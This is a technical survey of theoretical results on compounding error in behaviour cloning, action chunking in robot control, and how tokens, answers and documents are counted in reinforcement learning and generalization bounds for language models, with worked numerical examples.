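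Let L be the probability that the clone would choose a different action from the expert, averaged over the steps of the expert's runs. If both start from the same state and face the same randomness, their runs are identical until they first choose different actions. The probability that this happens within H steps is at most H·L, and the clone can then lose at most R, the range of the total reward. Its regret is therefore at most R·H·L. If each step can earn up to one point, R equals H and the bound is H²L.

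Suppose a robot earns a point for every step it stays on the track, and any mistake takes it off the track for good. If it has a 0.001 probability of making a mistake at each step, it loses on average about 5 points in a run of 100 steps and about 19 in a run of 200. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that regret can grow this way, using an example with only three states.

The usual remedy was to involve the expert during training. In DAgger, a method from 2011, the clone controls the system and the expert gives the right action for each state the clone reaches. The regret then grows linearly with H if the expert could recover from any single wrong action with a small fixed loss in performance.

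### How log loss removes the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the quadratic growth comes partly from how the older analysis measures error. An average error of 0.001 over runs of 100 steps could mean that the clone makes one wrong step in 10% of runs, or 100 wrong steps in 0.1% of runs. The product H·L, here 100 × 0.001 = 10%, allows for the first case, which is worse because more runs deviate.

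Foster and colleagues bound the share of runs with any disagreement directly. Their learner minimizes the *log loss*, the sum of −log p over all demonstrated steps, where p is the probability that the policy gives to the action the expert took. This is the standard loss for training language models. Minimizing it amounts to finding the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most likely, so the learner estimates a distribution over whole runs. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1−δ, the regret after n demonstrations is at most

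8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. H does not appear. The proof uses the fact that the probability of a disagreement somewhere in a run is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement.

The track robot from the first section has 16¹⁰⁰ policies, so with δ = 0.05 the logarithm is about 281. About 22,500 demonstrations are enough to bring the regret down to 10% of R, whether each lasts 100 steps or 10,000. The longer demonstrations contain a hundred times as much data, so the result is independent of the horizon only if n counts whole demonstrations. If every step can earn a point, R grows with H, and the number of demonstrations needed to keep the regret below a fixed number of points grows linearly with H.

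Two further conditions are that the expert's policy is among the candidates and that the number of candidates does not grow with H. If the robot could use a different policy at every step, there would be 16^(100H) candidates, and runs of 100 steps would require 2.2 million demonstrations. Most neural networks use the same parameters at every step, so Foster and colleagues consider the favourable case the relevant one. They prove that in this case no method can in general improve on the linear growth, even one that can query the expert during training. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, regret as a fraction of the possible reward did not increase with the length of the run.

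If the expert's policy is stochastic, regret falls only as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. When each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given regret then grows as H² in the worst case, where H is the number of steps, even with log loss.

### What it means to be close to the expert

Both results assume that the learner can make its distance from the expert small. Ross and Bagnell measure this distance as the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert. Foster and colleagues use the *Hellinger distance*, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap, and apply it to the distributions over whole runs. With a finite list of actions and enough data, a learner can make either distance small.

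*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that this is impossible for deterministic policies whose actions are real numbers. In its example, the expert's action is an unknown function of a single number between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than that number. From n examples, a learner can approximate the function with an error of about 1/n. But it will almost never match the expert's action exactly, so L is 1 and the bound R·H·L is useless. The Hellinger distance doesn't help either, because a policy that always chooses a steering angle of 0.500 has no overlap with one that always chooses 0.501, so the two count as completely different.

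A useful theory of continuous actions therefore has to measure how far apart the two actions are and consider how a small difference affects the physical system.

### Two systems that look alike

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the clone's error can grow exponentially with H even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is *exponentially stable*, both when left to itself (in *open loop*) and under the expert's control (in *closed loop*). Exponentially stable here means that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, apart from an initial multiple.

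In the proof, the learner could be in either of two systems. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and near the origin every demonstration lies on the y-axis. The two systems and their experts behave identically there, so no amount of this data can show which system the learner is in. The expert's response to y cancels the influence of y on x, and the clone has to copy that response. But the data doesn't determine how the clone responds to x.

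Near the origin, a smooth policy is almost linear, so its response to x is some multiple a of x. With the construction's parameter set to 1/2, each step multiplies x by

- 1.5 + a in system 1;
- −0.875 + a in system 2.

An error in x shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. System 1 therefore needs a value of a between −2.5 and −0.5, and system 2 needs one between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, gives multipliers of 1.1875 and −1.1875, so an error grows 31-fold in 20 steps in either system. Each expert knows its own system and can eliminate the error in one step.

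Applying no control would also be safe, since both systems settle at the origin on their own. In system 1, however, the influence of y keeps x from growing, and a clone that copies the expert cancels that influence. The initial error in x comes from another region of the state space, where the expert follows a complicated function that the learner can only approximate.

The full theorem applies to *simple* policies, whose average action is a smooth function of the current state and whose random noise, if any, does not depend on the state. If the best possible error on the demonstrations is of order ε, any algorithm that returns a simple policy has a regret of at least order 1.05^H·ε on one of the problems, up to a ceiling set by how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 132 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. This holds however the algorithm uses the demonstrations, and even if it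 also knows the costs.

In a simulation of a system built this way, the clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error when controlling the system rose. Purely random actions did better over time than every learned policy. A developer who relied on recorded data, the easiest test to run, would have wrongly concluded that the clone was getting better at control.

### Ways around the lower bound

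The argument depends on the learner not knowing the system's dynamics, because a learner that knew them could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that their construction fails if any one of the restrictions on simple policies is dropped.

The benefit of memory is the easiest to see. Suppose each step multiplies the error by either 1.2 or −1.2, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy that sees only the current state must guess the sign. One that remembers the previous state and action can work it out after a single step and then cancel the error. Policies that jump abruptly between actions, or whose noise depends on the state, can also avoid this growth in error. This may help to explain the success of *diffusion policies*, neural networks that produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random start. Engineers usually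 justify them by their ability to represent several ways of doing a task, but Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that they may help even when the expert has only one.

Better data can also keep errors from growing exponentially with H. If the expert's states are spread widely enough around its usual path, the demonstrations show how it corrects errors in every direction. For a given error on the demonstrations, the regret of plain behaviour cloning then grows only linearly with H. This requires the system to be stable only under the expert's control. If the system is unstable in open loop and the data is not spread out, the error can grow as 2^H with any algorithm or policy class, provided that the state has enough dimensions.

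A designer might instead try to return to the discrete case by dividing each action's range into bins. A learner can predict the exact bin, so the log-loss theory applies. But the robot then carries out the bin's representative value instead of the expert's action, and more data does not remove this difference. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the difference can also compound exponentially.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the rounding error has only a polynomial effect if the system is stable along the expert's runs and the policy over bins is smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that nearby states give almost the same action probabilities. A deterministic policy that steers at 0.500 in one state and 0.501 in a nearby state is smooth in the ordinary sense but not in the probabilistic sense, because it never takes the same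 action in both. Ordinary smoothness is not enough, since Cao and Xie show that such policies can still have exponential error. Their result therefore does not contradict the lower bound.

They also find that bins learned by a neural network can have a small average rounding error on the demonstrations and still violate the smoothness condition, causing large regret. The average error is therefore not a sufficient test of a set of bins. Bins of fixed width are safer in this respect.

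### Action chunks in stable systems

An *action chunk* is a sequence of actions that a policy predicts from one observation and executes without a new observation. It resembles an option that doesn't use the state while it runs. Nearly all current robot policies trained on demonstrations use chunks.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) proves that chunks can remove the exponential growth. The proof assumes that the system is exponentially stable in open loop and that the policy's actions change at a limited rate as the state changes. The policy must also belong to a class that would be stable on some imagined model of the system, which need not resemble the real one. If the chunks are long enough, the squared error over a whole run is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations.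 The constant depends on the system's stability, not on the length of the run.

A rough calculation shows why. During a chunk, the clone cannot respond to its own errors, so it cannot amplify them, and the system's stability shrinks them. Suppose they shrink by 20% per step, and the clone's reaction at its next observation can enlarge the remaining error at most 20-fold. After a chunk of ℓ steps, the error has changed by a factor of at most 20 · 0.8^ℓ, which falls below 1 once ℓ reaches 14. If the reaction could enlarge the error 400-fold, 27 steps would be enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the amplification, and chunks longer than this add little benefit.

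The calculation fails without open-loop stability, which is why Zhang and colleagues call chunking "not a silver bullet". If errors grew by 10% per step, 14 steps without feedback would multiply them by 3.8.

Whether the stability assumption holds can depend on what the designer calls an action. If the policy's actions are target positions for a robot's hand, a fast low-level controller moves the hand to each target, and the system the policy acts on is stable. If the actions are motor torques, the system may not be stable, even with the same arm and the same task, and the theorem may not apply.

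The clone also has to carry out the chunks it predicts. A policy that predicts eight actions, performs only the first and then predicts again still reacts at every step, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it. On a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate.

For systems that are unstable in open loop, the recommendation is to change the training data. Small random disturbances push the robot off course during some demonstrations, but the dataset records the action the expert intended. The clone is then trained on examples of the expert recovering. The other demonstrations should remain undisturbed, because a clone trained only on disturbed ones can end up with a lasting error.

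### Old observations instead of fewer decisions

Robotics researchers had a simpler explanation of why chunks help. If regret grows with the number of decisions, deciding once every k steps shortens the horizon from H to H/k and so reduces regret. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues tested this explanation against others in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026).

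Their main benchmark was Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They trained diffusion policies to predict the next 20 actions from camera images and the robot's own position, and then used the same trained networks in different ways:

- A *single-step* policy carries out only the first predicted action and then looks again.
- A *chunked* policy carries out the first ten actions before it looks again.
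- A *delayed* policy chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on an observation from five steps earlier, about a quarter of a second.

The delayed policy succeeded in 94.0% of attempts, compared with 89.2% for chunks and 68.9% for single steps. It makes as many decisions as the single-step policy, which suggests that the advantage of chunks does not come from making fewer decisions.

The table gives success rates in percent for Libero-90, for a smaller Libero suite, and for four tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. For the Robomimic tasks, Lazzati and colleagues report the best result among the chunk lengths and delays they tried. The last column gives results for a policy that picks a random delay between zero and nine steps each time it acts.

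| Tasks | Single-step | Chunked | Delayed | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

An old observation can be more useful than a new one, partly because of how people move. In one task, the demonstrators reached a drawer handle, paused for several steps and then pulled. Nothing visible changes during the pause, so a single-step policy's observation doesn't show how long the pause has lasted. A delayed policy uses an older observation, which can still show the approach to the handle. Across Libero-90, the network predicted the demonstrators' actions best from observations about ten steps old.

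This is only part of the explanation, because chunks did not clearly help more in tasks where old observations improved the predictions more. Lazzati and colleagues say compounding error is another part. A state from five steps ago has had less time to drift from the demonstrations than the current state, so the network is more likely to respond to it correctly.

On Robomimic, a fixed delay recovered only some of the gain. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to *implicit ensembling*. A network trained on chunks learns to predict each action from observations of many different ages, so it resembles an ensemble, a group of predictors that make different errors. A fixed delay uses only one of these predictors, while random delays use them all without carrying out a chunk. Random delays nearly matched or exceeded the chunked policy on every task. In three tasks with a real robot arm, a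 fixed delay did better than single steps but generally worse than chunks, while random delays did at least as well as chunks.

True ensembles of five separately trained networks did better still, raising the success rate on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5%. But the ensemble explanation is incomplete, because an ensemble normally averages its members' predictions. When Lazzati and colleagues averaged the predictions from different delays, success on Tool Hang was only 42.2%, compared with 71.8% for picking one at random. They conclude that the randomness itself is important, but they don't explain why.

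### An exponent that looks like a shorter horizon

Lazzati and colleagues also prove bounds on compounding error, and these show how easily a reader could arrive at the wrong explanation. They assume a deterministic system that never enlarges a difference between two states but need not shrink it either. For both chunks of length k and a delay of k steps, the regret is at most of order

(k+1)^(H/k) · ε,

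where ε limits the clone's average error on the expert's states. For chunks they also give a matching lower bound. The theorem as printed has the exponent k/H, but the proof gives H/k.

The proof uses an expert that moves in a straight line. The clone moves forward correctly, but at each decision it chooses a sideways step equal to ε plus its current distance d from the line. With single steps, the distance goes from d to 2d + ε each time, and reaches (2^H − 1)ε after H steps. With chunks, the clone repeats the same sideways step k times before it looks again, so d becomes (k+1)d + kε. After H/k chunks, the distance is

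((k+1)^(H/k) − 1) · ε.

For H = 40 and k = 1, this is (2⁴⁰ − 1)ε, or about 1.1 × 10¹² ε. For k = 8, it is (9⁵ − 1)ε, or 59,048 ε. If ε were a micrometre, the single-step clone would end up 1,100 kilometres from the line and the chunked clone 6 centimetres from it. The regret, which adds up the distances over the run, is about 1.1 × 10¹² ε for the single-step clone and 266,000 ε for the chunked one. No workshop robot behaves like this, because the example makes every error push in the same direction and puts no limit on the distance.

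In the straight-line example, the error grows more slowly because the policy acts on older observations, not because chunks shorten the horizon. The delayed policy makes all 40 decisions, yet it has the same upper bound as the chunked policy, with H/k in the exponent. A clone that always acts on an observation eight steps old ends up only 4,436ε from the line, closer than the clone with chunks of eight. With a delay of four steps, which is nearer to the average age of an observation within such a chunk, the distance is 119,304ε.

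A theorem can therefore correctly predict an improvement even when people are wrong about what causes it in practice. The bound contains only H, k and ε, and both explanations fit it. An experiment that separated the number of decisions from the age of the observations was needed to decide between them. This matters to engineers because someone who believed the improvement came from the shorter horizon would have no reason to try a delayed policy.

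Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of chunks to stability, and they prove that the benefit exists even when the expert reacts only to the current state and the learner sees that state completely. Human pauses play no part in their setting. They show that long enough chunks are sufficient in a stable system, which does not rule out delays also being sufficient. Lazzati and colleagues also find that chunks reduce compounding error, and disagree only with the claim that this requires fewer decisions. The bound from Lazzati and colleagues remains exponential in H for any fixed k, because their system does not shrink errors, whereas the bound from Zhang and colleagues does not grow with H. An engineer would have to know which assumption describes the robot before quoting either bound.

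The size of the gain also depends on the data. On Libero-90, chunks beat single steps by 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task, but by 20 points with 50 demonstrations. With π0.5, a large pretrained robot model, single steps already succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts on the other Libero suites. Lazzati and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the model's developers had removed pauses from the demonstrations.

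The experiments on delays used controllers that act 15 to 20 times per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunked ones. The delayed policies improved significantly when Lazzati and colleagues treated five consecutive actions as one, which reduced the rate to between 10 and 20 decisions per second. People correct visually guided movements only about 2 to 10 times per second, so at 50 to 60 actions per second, many consecutive actions in a demonstration probably belong to the same human decision.

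## What counts as one action or one data point in a language model

A language model writes one *token*, a word or word fragment, at a time. The developer who trains it must decide how many tokens make up one decision, just as a robot's designer decides how many motor commands do. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, a grader scores the finished answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In one variety, the grader is a program that may, for example, compare a numerical answer with the known solution. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists this variety as the newest of three methods for turning a raw text predictor into a useful model.

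### One choice or ten

In the *answer-level* formalization, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action. This is a *contextual bandit*, a slot-machine problem in which the best arm depends on the prompt. In the *token-level* formalization, each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) formulates this as an undiscounted MDP. The reward is zero until the model emits the token that ends the answer, when it equals the score of the whole answer.

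With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token answer is either one choice among 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, or ten choices among 50,000.

The objective is the same whether one action is a token or a whole answer. A model's probability of giving an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token given the text before it. Any policy over tokens therefore defines a policy over answers, and vice versa. Since the only reward comes at the end, corresponding policies have the same expected total reward.

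This is serialization again, except that answers differ in length. Majeed and Hutter's codes all have the same length, so discounting shrinks every policy's value by the same factor. Here, discounting would shrink the value of longer answers more. With γ = 0.99 per token, a correct answer of 100 tokens would be worth 0.37 and one of 1,000 tokens 0.00004, so the model would learn to give short answers even when longer ones are more likely to be correct. The two formalizations agree only if the token steps are undiscounted.

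Treating each token as an action, instead of the whole answer, reduces the number of actions from 10⁴⁷ to 50,000, but it doesn't reduce the number of state-action pairs. Every possible beginning of a ten-token answer is a separate state, so there are about 2 × 10⁴² states. Multiplying by 50,000 actions gives about 10⁴⁷ pairs, as many as there were answers. A tabular bound therefore doesn't improve, and the horizon grows from one step to ten.

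### What a useful token-level bound has to assume

Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, proved that without further structure the exponential cost is unavoidable. Their learner answers T queries, chooses each token without going back, and sees a noisy score only for the finished answer. Suppose the query is always the same and the scores follow no pattern. With n tokens in the vocabulary and answers of up to L tokens, the worst-case regret of any method is at least of order

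min(√(nᴸT), T).

Regret of order T means that the learner never gets appreciably better. For n = 50,000 and L = 10, the first term drops below the second only after about 10⁴⁷ answers. Known features alone don't guarantee lower regret. Even if the score is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, the worst-case regret is still proportional to T, because the first token may give no information about which continuations are good.

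Shin and colleagues propose an extra assumption, "diminishing distance with more commons", under which adding the same token to two partial answers of the same length never increases the difference between their values. A learner can then build an answer greedily. To choose each token, it tries every possible next token, ends the answer there, collects scores and keeps the best one. Under a slight variant of the assumption, the regret is of order nL·T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms.

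For ten tokens from the full vocabulary, this falls below T after about 10¹⁷ answers, which is thirty orders of magnitude better but still far too many to be practical. In their simulation, Shin and colleagues let every algorithm choose among only 15 candidate tokens at each position. For ten positions, the same rough calculation then gives 3.4 million answers. As with options, though, this regret does not include any loss from restricting the choice to a shortlist.

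Their second bound applies to scores that are a weighted sum of features. It grows only as L√T, again ignoring logarithms, and allows the query to change, but it needs more assumptions. One is that the first token at which an answer departs from the best one hardly changes the value. Another is, roughly, that complete answers reveal enough about the features of partial ones.

The main assumption fails in many cases involving code, proofs and arithmetic, the tasks for which automatic grading is most common. For example, two unfinished programs may differ in one line. Neither runs, so both have a value of 0. When the same last line is added to both, one may work while the other crashes. The difference between their values has then grown from 0 to 1, which violates the assumption.

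Shin and colleagues tested the assumption on two datasets of questions and answers. They compared a Llama 3 model's internal representations of pairs of texts and found that the average distance between the representations fell as the texts shared more final tokens. However, the theorem needs the assumption to hold for the user's scores and for every pair of texts, while the test measured only average distances between representations.

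### Rewarding outcomes or steps

A grader can score either the final result alone, called *outcome supervision*, or every step of the reasoning, called *process supervision*. Scoring every step seems far more informative, but it takes a lot of work when people have to read them all.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that for learning from a fixed dataset, outcome supervision is statistically no harder, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Suppose the dataset contains n runs of H steps, each with only its total reward, and the total is the sum of unknown step rewards. From a set of N candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the learner picks the one whose sums fit the totals best. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any method that requires them. With probability at least 1−δ, the error in the estimated value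 of any policy is at most of order

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n).

C measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the evaluated policy reaches the pair to how often the policy that produced the data did. To reduce the error to ε, n has to grow as H³C/ε². Even with step rewards, the worst case requires about C/ε² runs, so outcome supervision adds at most a polynomial factor in H.

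Surprisingly, fitting totals is enough, even though errors in the step rewards could cancel. The estimate might be 0.3 too high before some state and 0.3 too low after it, and every total would still be right. But if many runs enter and leave that state by different routes, their totals can all be right only if the estimate is 0.3 too high on every route in and 0.3 too low on every route out. The estimated total is then also right for a new policy that combines an old route in with a different old route out. The proof makes this precise, and it accounts for the difference between the policies state by state instead of over whole runs.

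That argument relies on states recurring, and in the token-level formalization they don't. Suppose a run has 20 steps with two options each, the data come from choosing by coin flip, and the policy of interest always takes the first option. If the state is just the step number, the policy takes each of its state-action pairs twice as often as the data do, so C = 2. With the same data and policy, if the state is the text so far, the last pair contains all 20 choices. Coin flips produce that sequence once in 2²⁰ runs on average, so C is about a million, and the theorem requires 524,288 times as many runs.

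Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-level language models, their coverage condition essentially becomes coverage of whole answers. The comparison between outcome and step rewards still holds, because the guarantee for step rewards depends on the same coverage coefficient, C. But both guarantees may be useless unless the new policy stays close to the one that generated the data, or unless someone finds a way to summarize the text so that the same summaries recur. The theorem also applies only to fixed datasets, and they leave learners that generate new answers during training to future work.

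#### A claimed gap of n/log n

A verifier is a program that judges whether a chain of n reasoning steps reaches the right answer. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, Guo (2026) claims that learning a verifier takes on the order of n/log n times as many examples with final labels as with step labels, provided that different models can reach the same answers through different intermediate steps.

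The thesis gives a ratio of 6.7 for 20 steps. This is the value of n/ln n at n = 20, although the thesis describes it as measured in one remark. The measured ratio is 4.8 ± 0.3, from a set of mathematics problems with an average of 14.3 steps. The formula predicts 5.4 for that length, or 4.1 after a correction for wrong step labels. The measurement roughly agrees with the formula, but one ratio at one average length cannot show how the ratio grows with n.

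The printed proof does not establish n/log n growth either. After T examples, it bounds the error from above by d·n·ln(T/n)/T with step labels, and from below by d·n·ln(T)/T with final labels, where d measures the complexity of the models. These bounds differ only inside the logarithm. If n = 20 and d·n divided by the target error is 100,000, then 1.1 million examples are enough with step labels, and at least 1.4 million are necessary with final labels. That proves a ratio of at least 1.3, while n/log n would be 6.7. The longer version of the proof in the appendix ends with estimates under which step labels need *more* examples, by a logarithmic factor. I would treat n/log n as a conjecture with one encouraging data point.

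Even if it is correct, it does not contradict Jia and colleagues. Guo points out that their theorem allows a factor of H³ in the number of runs, which is 8,000 when H is 20 steps, so a factor of 6.7 is well within that limit. Guo also notes that the tasks differ, since one learner produces a policy and the other a verifier.

Neither "no harder up to polynomial factors" nor "6.7 times as many examples" accounts for the number of labels, so both are incomplete for someone with a budget. A 20-step chain has one final label but 20 step labels. If learning from final labels requires 6.7 times as many chains, learning from step labels still requires about three times as many labels. At the measured ratio of 4.8 for 14.3 steps, the factor is again about three. Process supervision is therefore the better choice when chains are scarce, but not when labels are scarce, particularly if a program can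 check the final answer for free.

#### Step scores without step labels

Developers often produce step scores automatically, by letting a model finish the answer many times from each step and recording how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues show that the best policy can depend on which number is then used as the reward. The *advantage* of a step is the expected final reward after taking it minus the expected final reward before. Using the advantages of any policy as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, for much the same reason as potential-based shaping does. Using the expected reward after each step, with nothing subtracted, can change the best policy, because a reward at step 20 is then counted in the scores of all 20 steps, while a reward at step 1 is counted once. Jia and colleagues construct an example in which the resulting policy loses at least a third of the largest possible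 total reward.

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a step checker using only outcome labels. The model reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if that final prediction is right, regardless of how it marked the steps. After training on 3,200 labelled solutions, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. A much larger checker, trained on automatically generated step labels, scored 78.3.

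Fan and colleagues support this with an inequality. The information that the model's reasoning contains about which steps are right is at least

(uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning) − (uncertainty due to wrong predictions) − (uncertainty about the outcome that remains once all step labels are known).

If yes and no are equally likely at first, the model errs 5% of the time and the last term is 0.1 bits, the bound is 1 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.61 bits. It can never exceed one bit, because the outcome is yes or no. Locating the first error among 20 steps, or finding that there is none, can take up to 4.4 bits. The measured skill is therefore much greater than what the theorem guarantees, and some of it existed before training.

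The method should fail where the inequality's bound weakens, which happens if the model can guess the outcome without checking the steps, if training doesn't make its predictions accurate, or if the steps only loosely determine the outcome. On a benchmark for tool-using agents, where a task can succeed despite a bad step, the same model improved less, from 43.7% to 49.1%.

### What convergence guarantees for agents assume

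The algorithms that developers use to train language models are guaranteed, at best, to converge in the limit. In *SeeUPO*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked out when the common algorithms have this guarantee. They focus mainly on agents that act over several *turns*, for instance by calling a program, reading its output and calling another. Such agents allow a third formalization, in which the model's complete response in one turn is one action.

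| Method | One action is | Converges for a single answer | Converges over several turns | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A token | Yes | Yes | Perfect estimates of state values |
| GRPO | A token | No | No | |
| RLOO | A whole response | Yes | No | No discounting |
| GSPO | A whole response | Yes | No | No rescaling by the spread of rewards within a group |
| SeeUPO | A whole response | Not listed | Yes | Accurate advantage estimates, no state transitions |

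PPO uses a critic to estimate values. The other methods avoid the computation of training one. Instead, they generate a group of answers to the same prompt and credit each answer with its reward minus the group's average.

GRPO and GSPO both combine this credit with PPO's way of updating the policy, but the guarantee for a single answer depends on what counts as an action. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, but only one time in ten after a bad first line, and one answer succeeds despite starting badly. If each token is an action, the tokens after the first line should get a credit of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, but they get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 because the group average estimates the chance of success from the start of the answer. The error disappears if the whole answer is a single action, since there is no later state to misjudge, but it returns when there are several turns.

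SeeUPO avoids the problem by treating a conversation of several turns as a team of agents, one for each turn, that share the final reward. It updates the agents in reverse order, starting with the last turn, so each agent can adapt to later ones that have already improved, as in planning backwards from a goal. Hu and colleagues prove that this converges to the best policy overall if rewards are bounded, the advantage estimates are accurate and there are no state transitions.

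The last condition is easy to overlook in work on agents. In the proof, a turn's response depends only on the initial task and the model's own earlier responses. This remains true when the model interacts with a program that always gives the same output for the same input, since that output adds no new information, but not when it interacts with a website that changes, a server that sometimes fails or a customer who might say anything.

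The software differs from the proof in two more ways. The proof gives each turn its own policy, but in the software all turns share one network, so an update for the first turn also changes the policy for the last turn, which was supposed to be finished. Hu and colleagues argue that a large network has enough capacity to behave differently at each turn, and they suggest separate parameters as future work. The proof also assumes exact advantages, while the software estimates them from eight attempts per task.

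SeeUPO nevertheless did well in the paper's experiments. On two benchmarks that test agents on using apps and calling functions, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.8% with SeeUPO, 42.4% with GRPO and 39.4% with PPO. The guarantees do not predict this ranking, because PPO has a multi-turn guarantee and scored below GRPO, which has none. PPO's guarantee requires a perfect critic, which is not available in practice.

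#### Answers from a slightly different model

These convergence results also leave out a practical complication that Han and Hu analyse. Developers usually generate answers with one piece of software and update the model with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. The answers may also come from an older version of the model. The standard correction weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the model that generated it.

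At the answer level, this ratio is a product over all the tokens. If each token were 1% more likely under the new model, a 1,000-token answer would get a weight of about 21,000, and a few such answers could dominate the update. Token-level weights apply each ratio separately, so they stay close to 1. But they correct only the choice of the next token, and the text before that token still comes from the old model. The two kinds of weight therefore estimate gradients of different objectives, even though the two formalizations have the same objective.

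The token-level objective has a weaker guarantee. A small enough improvement in it makes the new policy better than the policy that generated the answers. If the software that generates the answers performs slightly worse than the model in training, an update can make the model better than that software but worse than it was before.

Developers also often cap extreme weights, and then adding 1 to every reward can change the update. Han and Hu show that with answer-level weights, subtracting the group's average reward removes this effect. With capped token-level weights, the same subtraction generally leaves a bias, so the developer has to make a further correction at every token.

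### Documents or tokens as data points

The theorems so far concern models that learn from rewards. Before that stage, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A *generalization bound* limits how much worse the model's predictions can be on new text than on its training text. This guarantee also depends on whether a data point is a token or a document, since a dataset has many more tokens than documents.

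A simple version of such a bound says that, with probability at least 1−δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ·√((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)),

where b is the number of bits needed to describe the trained model, m is the number of data points and Δ is the range of the loss. A model with a short description cannot have memorized much, so its training loss is good evidence. The bound is *vacuous* if it is no better than what random guessing achieves.

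OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, has about 8 million documents and 9 billion tokens. For the last term to be at most a tenth of Δ, the description of the model has to fit into about 29 kilobytes if m counts documents, or 32 megabytes if m counts tokens. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, which take up about 250 megabytes at two bytes each. Counting documents therefore requires compression drastic enough to damage the model, while counting tokens allows much milder compression.

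Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues counted documents as data points in one paper and tokens in another. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), which counts documents, compresses a model of GPT-2's size by training it through a small number of adjustable parameters and obtains a bound of roughly 12 bits per token. The bound is not vacuous, because guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits, but 12 bits is still the loss from guessing uniformly among 4,096 tokens. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) obtains a bound below 8 bits for a model of similar size, equivalent to guessing uniformly among fewer than 256 tokens. It also obtains non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

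But the two bounds guarantee different things. Documents are plausibly independent draws from one source, so the first bound covers the loss on a *new document* from that source. Tokens in a document clearly depend on one another, so the 2024 proof compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. These differences average out to zero however strongly the tokens depend on each other (the *martingale* property). The resulting bound covers the loss on a newly drawn next token after each context in the training set. If those contexts always determined the next token, the new token would equal the old one, and the bound would give no information beyond the training loss.

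The smaller bound therefore has a narrower guarantee, and only the weaker bound applies directly to a model's predictions on documents it has never seen.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi and colleagues, 2025) still counts each token as a data point, but its bound also accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. When developers enlarge the model and the dataset at a fixed ratio of parameters to tokens, this variation falls and the model becomes easier to compress, so the bound on the generalization gap shrinks.

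Guo reports non-vacuous token-level bounds for Llama 2 models adapted with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original network unchanged. The thesis divides its values by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which it gives as about 10.8. That is the logarithm of about 49,000, but Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which gives 10.4, so the published values look about 4% better than they should.

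All these bounds apply to a model predicting text that people wrote, where it is always given the true preceding tokens. When a model continues from its own text, errors can compound as they do in behaviour cloning. Suppose its log loss exceeds the best possible by 0.01 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the excess is 10 nats, which is too large to usefully limit how far the model's distribution of answers is from the human one. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for imitation limits that distance because it treats each complete demonstration as one data point.

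## How success and harm are counted

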